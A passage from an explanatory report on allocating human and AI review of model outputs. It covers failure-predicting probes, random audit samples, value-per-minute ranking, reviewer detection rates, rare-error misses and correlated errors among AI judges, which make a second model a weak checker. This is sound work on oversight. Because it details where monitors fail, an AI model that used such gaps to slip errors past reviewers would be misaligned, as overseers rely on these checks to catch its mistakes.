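| Gemma-2-9B | 21% / 26% | 38% / 44% | 53% / 58% | 22% / 33% |

The low capture rates at the 10% budget are partly unavoidable. The models got 30% to 40% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could catch only a quarter to a third of the errors. The probe caught 27% of Qwen's errors, so about four in five of the answers it selected were wrong. This limit would be higher for a system that fails less often.

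The difference between the methods is larger for confident errors. At a 20% review budget, the probes caught 26% to 40% of these errors, including the results from a second probe that reads the activations before the model answers. The output-based scores caught 7% to 25%. Random choice would catch 20%, so for Llama the output-based scores were worse than random. They prioritized answers where the model's output showed uncertainty, which left fewer reviews for errors it made consistently.

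Llama's confident errors made up only 5% of all its answers, so this weakness hardly affected the total number of errors caught. But users are less likely to notice a confident error themselves. A supervisor who expects users to question hesitant answers could therefore prefer the probe even when the overall capture rates are equal.

The probe's advantage may not carry over to other tasks. When Wang trained a probe on one of two sets of financial questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually leaving it worse than the output scores. The second set also had too few errors to establish that the probe improved review.

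### Why some checks should be random

If the insurer's staff check only the 100 riskiest answers and find 32 errors, they can't conclude that the model fails 32% of the time, and they don't know how many errors remain among the other 900 answers. They can estimate both the overall error rate and the number of remaining errors by also checking a random sample of those 900.

Suppose staff use 80 checks for the riskiest answers and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 920. With the bell-curve predictor, the first group catches about 28 errors and the second about 1. The total is 29 instead of 32, so the random checks cost about three caught errors a week. The supervisor can then estimate the total number of errors in the batch, including those already caught:

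$$\text{estimated errors} = k_T + (N - n_T)\,\frac{k_R}{n_R}$$

N is the number of answers, n_T and k_T are the numbers of targeted checks and errors they found, and n_R and k_R are the corresponding numbers for the random checks. After ten weeks, staff might have found 280 errors in 800 targeted checks and 11 in 200 random ones. The estimate is then 280 + 9,200 × 11/200 = 786 errors, close to the true 800, with a standard error of about 150. One week's 20 random checks would give an estimate of around 80 with a standard error of about 47, which is too rough to show whether the model is getting worse.

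Random checks can also reveal errors that the predictor misses. Suppose the insurer introduces a new policy document, and the model gives 30 wrong answers about it each week, all with low risk scores. Targeted checks would never find them. Twenty random checks a week would find one about every week and a half, and after seeing several errors about the same document, the supervisor would know to add a rule or retrain the predictor. Retraining only on answers with high risk scores would not teach the predictor to flag these errors.

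The supervisor can make the random checks more informative by dividing them unevenly between kinds of work. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among many tasks to estimate an average for each. The best number of labels for task q is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where w is the importance of the task, c is the cost of a label and A is the variation that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. Suppose half of the insurer's unselected answers concern travel and half concern homes, and the model fails 20% of the first kind and 2% of the second. If importance and cost are equal, the rule gives travel about 15 of the 20 random checks and homes about 5. (For an overall estimate, the supervisor should calculate each kind's error rate separately and then combine them by the number of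 answers.)

These failure rates are unknown at the start. Ye and colleagues begin with three labels for each task, then choose each new label by how much they expect it to improve the estimates relative to its cost. They add an allowance for uncertainty, so a task that looked easy because of a few lucky labels gets more labels. Every task continues to receive some of the labels.

In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, for which GPT-4.1-mini had predicted people's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. A supervisor's gain is therefore likely to be modest unless the kinds of work differ greatly. The method suits the random part of the budget because it aims to estimate averages, not to catch individual errors.

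### Risk and the value of a review

The policies so far treat all errors alike. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 80 errors would cost $1,000 each and the other 60 would cost $50 each, a total of $23,000. If the 32 errors caught using the predictor include both kinds in proportion, catching them saves an average of $287.50 each, or $9,200 in total. Now suppose staff multiply each answer's risk of error by the amount at stake and check the 100 answers with the highest results. If they catch 14 of the $1,000 errors and 10 of the $50 errors, they save $14,500 despite catching eight fewer errors.

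The chance of fixing an error and the time needed to check it also matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine all four:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk} \times \text{chance of fixing} \times \text{cost of the error}}{\text{cost of the review}}$$

Suppose two answers would each cost $100 if wrong. The first has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the relevant rules are ambiguous, so a reviewer would need 20 minutes and have only a 30% chance of correcting an error. The expected saving from reviewing it is $18, or 90 cents a minute. The second has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer can check it against a table in 5 minutes and has a 90% chance of correcting an error. Its expected saving is $27, or $5.40 a minute. Ranking by value therefore puts the second answer first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

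When reviews take different amounts of time, the supervisor should set the budget in hours. Choosing reviews by value per minute is a good approximation, but it can waste time at the end of the day. A six-minute review worth $12 has a higher value per minute than a ten-minute review worth $15, but if only ten minutes are left and no other review fits into the remaining four, the ten-minute review saves more.

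Park and colleagues tested value ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had made half of the answers wrong by altering a number, overstating a claim or introducing some other error. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by value left 60.0%. Both are close to the minimum of 60%, since 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 errors. But reviewed errors could be corrected only where the source data allowed it, so 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with risk ranking and 71.6% with value ranking.

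The size of this gain depends on the design of the test, which used preset rules instead of human reviewers to decide which corrections succeeded. The researchers manually set the chance of fixing each type of error, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for an overstated claim. When they raised the settings that determine these chances by 0.2, value ranking did slightly worse than risk ranking.

Value ranking also left more of the serious errors unread, because the researchers had assumed these were harder to fix. They counted no benefit from withholding a wrong answer that nobody could correct. A supervisor who can withhold answers should include that benefit in the formula, or it will direct staff away from errors they could have stopped.

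### The amount of review a target requires

A supervisor may start with a required accuracy and ask how much review it takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI agents that audited 750 patient records. In one kind of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold would go to a human. The accuracy of the combined system is

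$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right result.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to choose the threshold, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its errors from its correct answers (an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601), so more cases could go through without review. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 required about a third more human review.

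The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower bound of its one-sided 95% confidence interval was at or above the target. GLM-5.2's policy reached 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, only 46% of policies qualified when the researchers aimed exactly at the target while choosing the threshold, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

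A better ranking doesn't always mean less review at a particular target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate when the researchers chose the thresholds, and Qwen's confidence ranked its errors better. But Qwen needed 61.9% of cases reviewed, and MiniMax needed 33.9%. Agents often gave the same few confidence values to many cases, so a small change in the threshold could send a large group to review. Comparing agents at several targets reduces the effect of these jumps.

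No one reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of them, although people may do worse on the cases selected for review than on average ones. GPT-5.4's policy would still have qualified if reviewers were right on at least 80.5% of their cases, and Sonnet 5's if they were right on at least 67.7%.

The insurer's results also change considerably if we assume that 90% of the checked answers are right after review, including those that were right to begin with. Without review, 92% of its answers are right. Checking the 100 riskiest raises this to 94.2%, while checking the 100 hardest for people raises it to only 92.4%. Checking 100 at random lowers it to 91.8%, because the reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

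## Choosing reviewers who can recognise the errors

The insurer's predictor puts 32 wrong answers among the 100 that its staff read each week, but sending an answer to review helps only if the reviewer sees that it is wrong. The *detection probability* is the chance that a particular reviewer, with the time and tools available, recognises a wrong answer as wrong. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong and d is the chance that the reviewer would detect the error, the expected number of detected errors is

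$$\sum_i p_i d_i$$

over all the answers under review.

Human difficulty affects how well reviewers detect errors, even where it predicts the model's failures badly. For example, staff might detect 80% of errors on questions that people find easy but 40% on those they find hard.

| How the 100 answers were chosen | Wrong answers read | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk: 20 errors on easy questions, 12 on hard ones | 32 | 21 |
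| Predicted risk: all 32 errors on hard questions | 32 | 13 |
| Hardest for people: all errors on hard questions | 14 | 6 |

The first two rows have the same capture rate, but staff stop eight more errors in the first. Choosing answers by human difficulty does worst because it finds fewer errors, and staff are least able to recognise the ones it finds.

The difficulty of a problem for humans is only a proxy for how likely they are to notice a wrong answer, because solving a problem can be much harder or much easier than checking an answer to it. The answer to a crossword clue may take an hour to find and a second to confirm. Anyone can count the words in a long report, but few readers would notice that a stated count is off by three. A supervisor should therefore measure directly, where possible, how often reviewers catch errors.

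### Reviewers who check and still miss the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each oversee an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was correct. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

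Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore not have revealed most of the missed defects.

Few of the misses came from skipping the review altogether. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step. In 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and in 40 they tested something specific to the task's requirements. This testing produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, and participants understood it in 30.

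One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to calculate a member's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer needs some idea of what might be wrong. A warning that names a likely weakness may therefore be more useful than a risk score alone, though the study did not test this.

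Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The share fixed also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Their checks were better targeted, but no more frequent. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

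AI agents also overlook available evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Reviewers of long runs should therefore search the record for observations that contradict the result, as well as checking the result itself.

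### When errors are rare

Participants in the coding study encountered a defect in four out of six tasks. Someone reviewing a reliable model's output sees errors far less often, and research on visual inspection suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. Outside the laboratory, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

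To find the cause, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations, though the true figure may be lower because smaller studies found larger shifts. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter review sessions would be a more natural remedy.

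These miss rates come from image searches and may not carry over to judging answers. If reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, a failure predictor has a second benefit. The insurer's answers are wrong 8% of the time overall but 32% of the time among those with the highest risk scores, so staff reading the high-risk answers have less reason to assume that everything is fine. Random checks would be affected most. If staff miss a third of the errors in a random sample, their estimate of errors among the unread answers will be a third too low.

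Planting known errors may help reviewers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays with a known target, and telling students afterwards where it was, improved detection of the real targets. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each kind. A supervisor should therefore plant wrong answers that resemble the model's real errors, because obviously wrong answers would probably teach reviewers to look for obvious errors.

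Planted errors also measure detection. If reviewers find 20 of 50, the estimated detection probability is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.07. (The supervisor has to remove the planted answers before anything goes to customers.)

### Measuring whether models make the same errors

A second AI model can check far more answers than people can, but it is a poor reviewer if it makes the same errors as the first. Counting how often two models agree doesn't show whether they share errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree at least that often.

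Suppose two such models answer the same 100 four-option questions. Each gets 10 wrong, including 6 that both get wrong, and on 4 of those 6 they choose the same wrong option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. In the example, the models gave the same wrong answer on 4 of these 6 questions, or 67%. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. This measure leaves out how often both models fail on the same question, which also matters when one is used to check the other.

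Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. In the example, both models are right on 86 questions and choose the same wrong option on 4, so c_obs is 0.90. Unrelated models would agree with probability

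$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{3} = 0.813$$

so κ is about 0.46. A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies. If the models reveal a probability for each option, CAPA uses these in place of single choices, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

Both groups found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm (33% expected by chance) and 42% on Hugging Face (13% expected by chance). By their regression for Helm, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.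 Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both exams.

Part of this trend may come from the questions, since those that strong models still get wrong may contain one especially tempting wrong option, and neither measure accounts for how tempting a wrong option is. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

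### What a similar model can predict and what it misses

When two models make similar errors, one model's failures help predict the other's. In the example, the first model has a 60% chance of being wrong on a question the second gets wrong, compared with about 4% on a question the second gets right. A supervisor who replaces a model can therefore start with the items the old one failed.

The same similarity makes the second model a worse checker. Suppose a supervisor reviews every question on which the two models disagree. There are 10 such questions, and they include 6 of the first model's 10 errors. If the models' errors were unrelated, reviewing every disagreement would catch 9.7 of the 10 on average. The 4 missed errors are also harder to doubt, because the second model appears to confirm them.

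Models that grade other models show this bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, because a model gets no credit for being right where the key is wrong.

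Newer models also tend to make errors on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between frontier judges' errors and those of small open models was only 0.07.

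A small model would catch more of the frontier judge's errors than a second frontier judge would, but it would also raise many more false alarms, because the small models were right only about 66% of the time. On these figures, a second frontier judge would disagree with the first on about 6% of items and catch about 40% of its errors. A small model would disagree on about 35% of items and catch about 55% of the errors, but only one in eight of its disagreements would reveal an error by the frontier judge. The small model is worth using if a person or a stronger check can sort through that many false alarms without much effort.

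Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Items on which people disagreed explained just 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. A reviewer therefore can't find most of the panel's shared errors by looking for items that divide people.

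### Assigning reviewers by type of item

People and models can complement each other if they struggle with different items. Suppose staff detect 80% of the insurer's errors on questions humans find easy and 40% on those humans find hard, while a checking model detects 40% and 60%. With 20 errors on easy questions and 12 on hard ones, staff alone would detect about 21 and the model alone about 15. Giving the easy questions to staff and the hard ones to the model would raise the total to about 23.

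Cong and colleagues provide evidence of such a difference in their study of summary grading. They measure a case's *residual judging difficulty* as the average distance between its actual grades and the grades predicted from the summary's overall quality, the grader's strictness and the aspect being graded. If the predicted grades for three graders are 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 and the actual grades are 5, 2 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, and the difficulty is 0.87.

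| Aspect of the summary | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Models had more trouble than people with factual consistency and less trouble with coherence, a difference that averages over all four aspects would hide. Even between expert graders and the larger models, the gap for consistency was 26 points. A supervisor could therefore send consistency checks to people and let models do more of the coherence grading.

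The measure detects erratic grades, but it misses errors that all the models make in the same way, because those errors shift the fitted quality and the case looks easy. The supervisor should compare some of the models' coherence grades with an expert's before relying on them. The models were all fairly small, so stronger ones may struggle with different aspects.

Predicting the difference for a single summary is harder. Cong and colleagues used features such as length and the number of digits and negations to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, and achieved an AUROC of only 0.63. Assigning whole types of check is therefore more practical for now.

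A model's accuracy as a reviewer can also depend on who wrote the text. *RealMath-Eval* had models grade high-school maths solutions. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 28.7% of real students' solutions, compared with 12.8% of AI-written solutions to the same problems. A second person who re-marked 50 of the students' solutions gave the same mark on 82% and was never two points off. A school would have good reason to have people grade students' work, even if a model graded AI-written solutions well enough.

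### Measuring overlap on the same cases

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure whether a model and their own clinicians fail on the same cases before they adopt it. Clinicians record a diagnosis without seeing the model's. The hospital runs the model on the same information, with its version fixed, and compares both answers with a reference diagnosis. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

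| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Both are actually wrong on 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many, so the errors overlap more than chance would explain.

The right-hand column is more directly useful for choosing a reviewer. The clinicians are right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, which suggests a detection probability of up to 80%. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, that limit would be 90.5%. Here, an overlap of twice the expected rate lowers detection by only about 10 percentage points.

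Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the expected rate, and collecting more cases if the result is uncertain. At the error rates in the example, even a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish reference diagnoses for that many cases, so they may have to accept a looser limit or use the audit mainly to find types of case that both members of the pair get wrong.

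The 80% is also an upper estimate because the clinicians worked alone, and they may adopt the model's answer once they see it. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even after 20 hours of training in using AI. Clinicians' answers can also influence the model. In another trial, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

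They therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. This takes longer than reading a finished answer, so an organisation with a small review budget might reserve it for cases where an error would be serious. The hospital should repeat the audit after each model update, because a more accurate version can still be harder to supervise if its remaining errors are on cases that the clinicians also get wrong.
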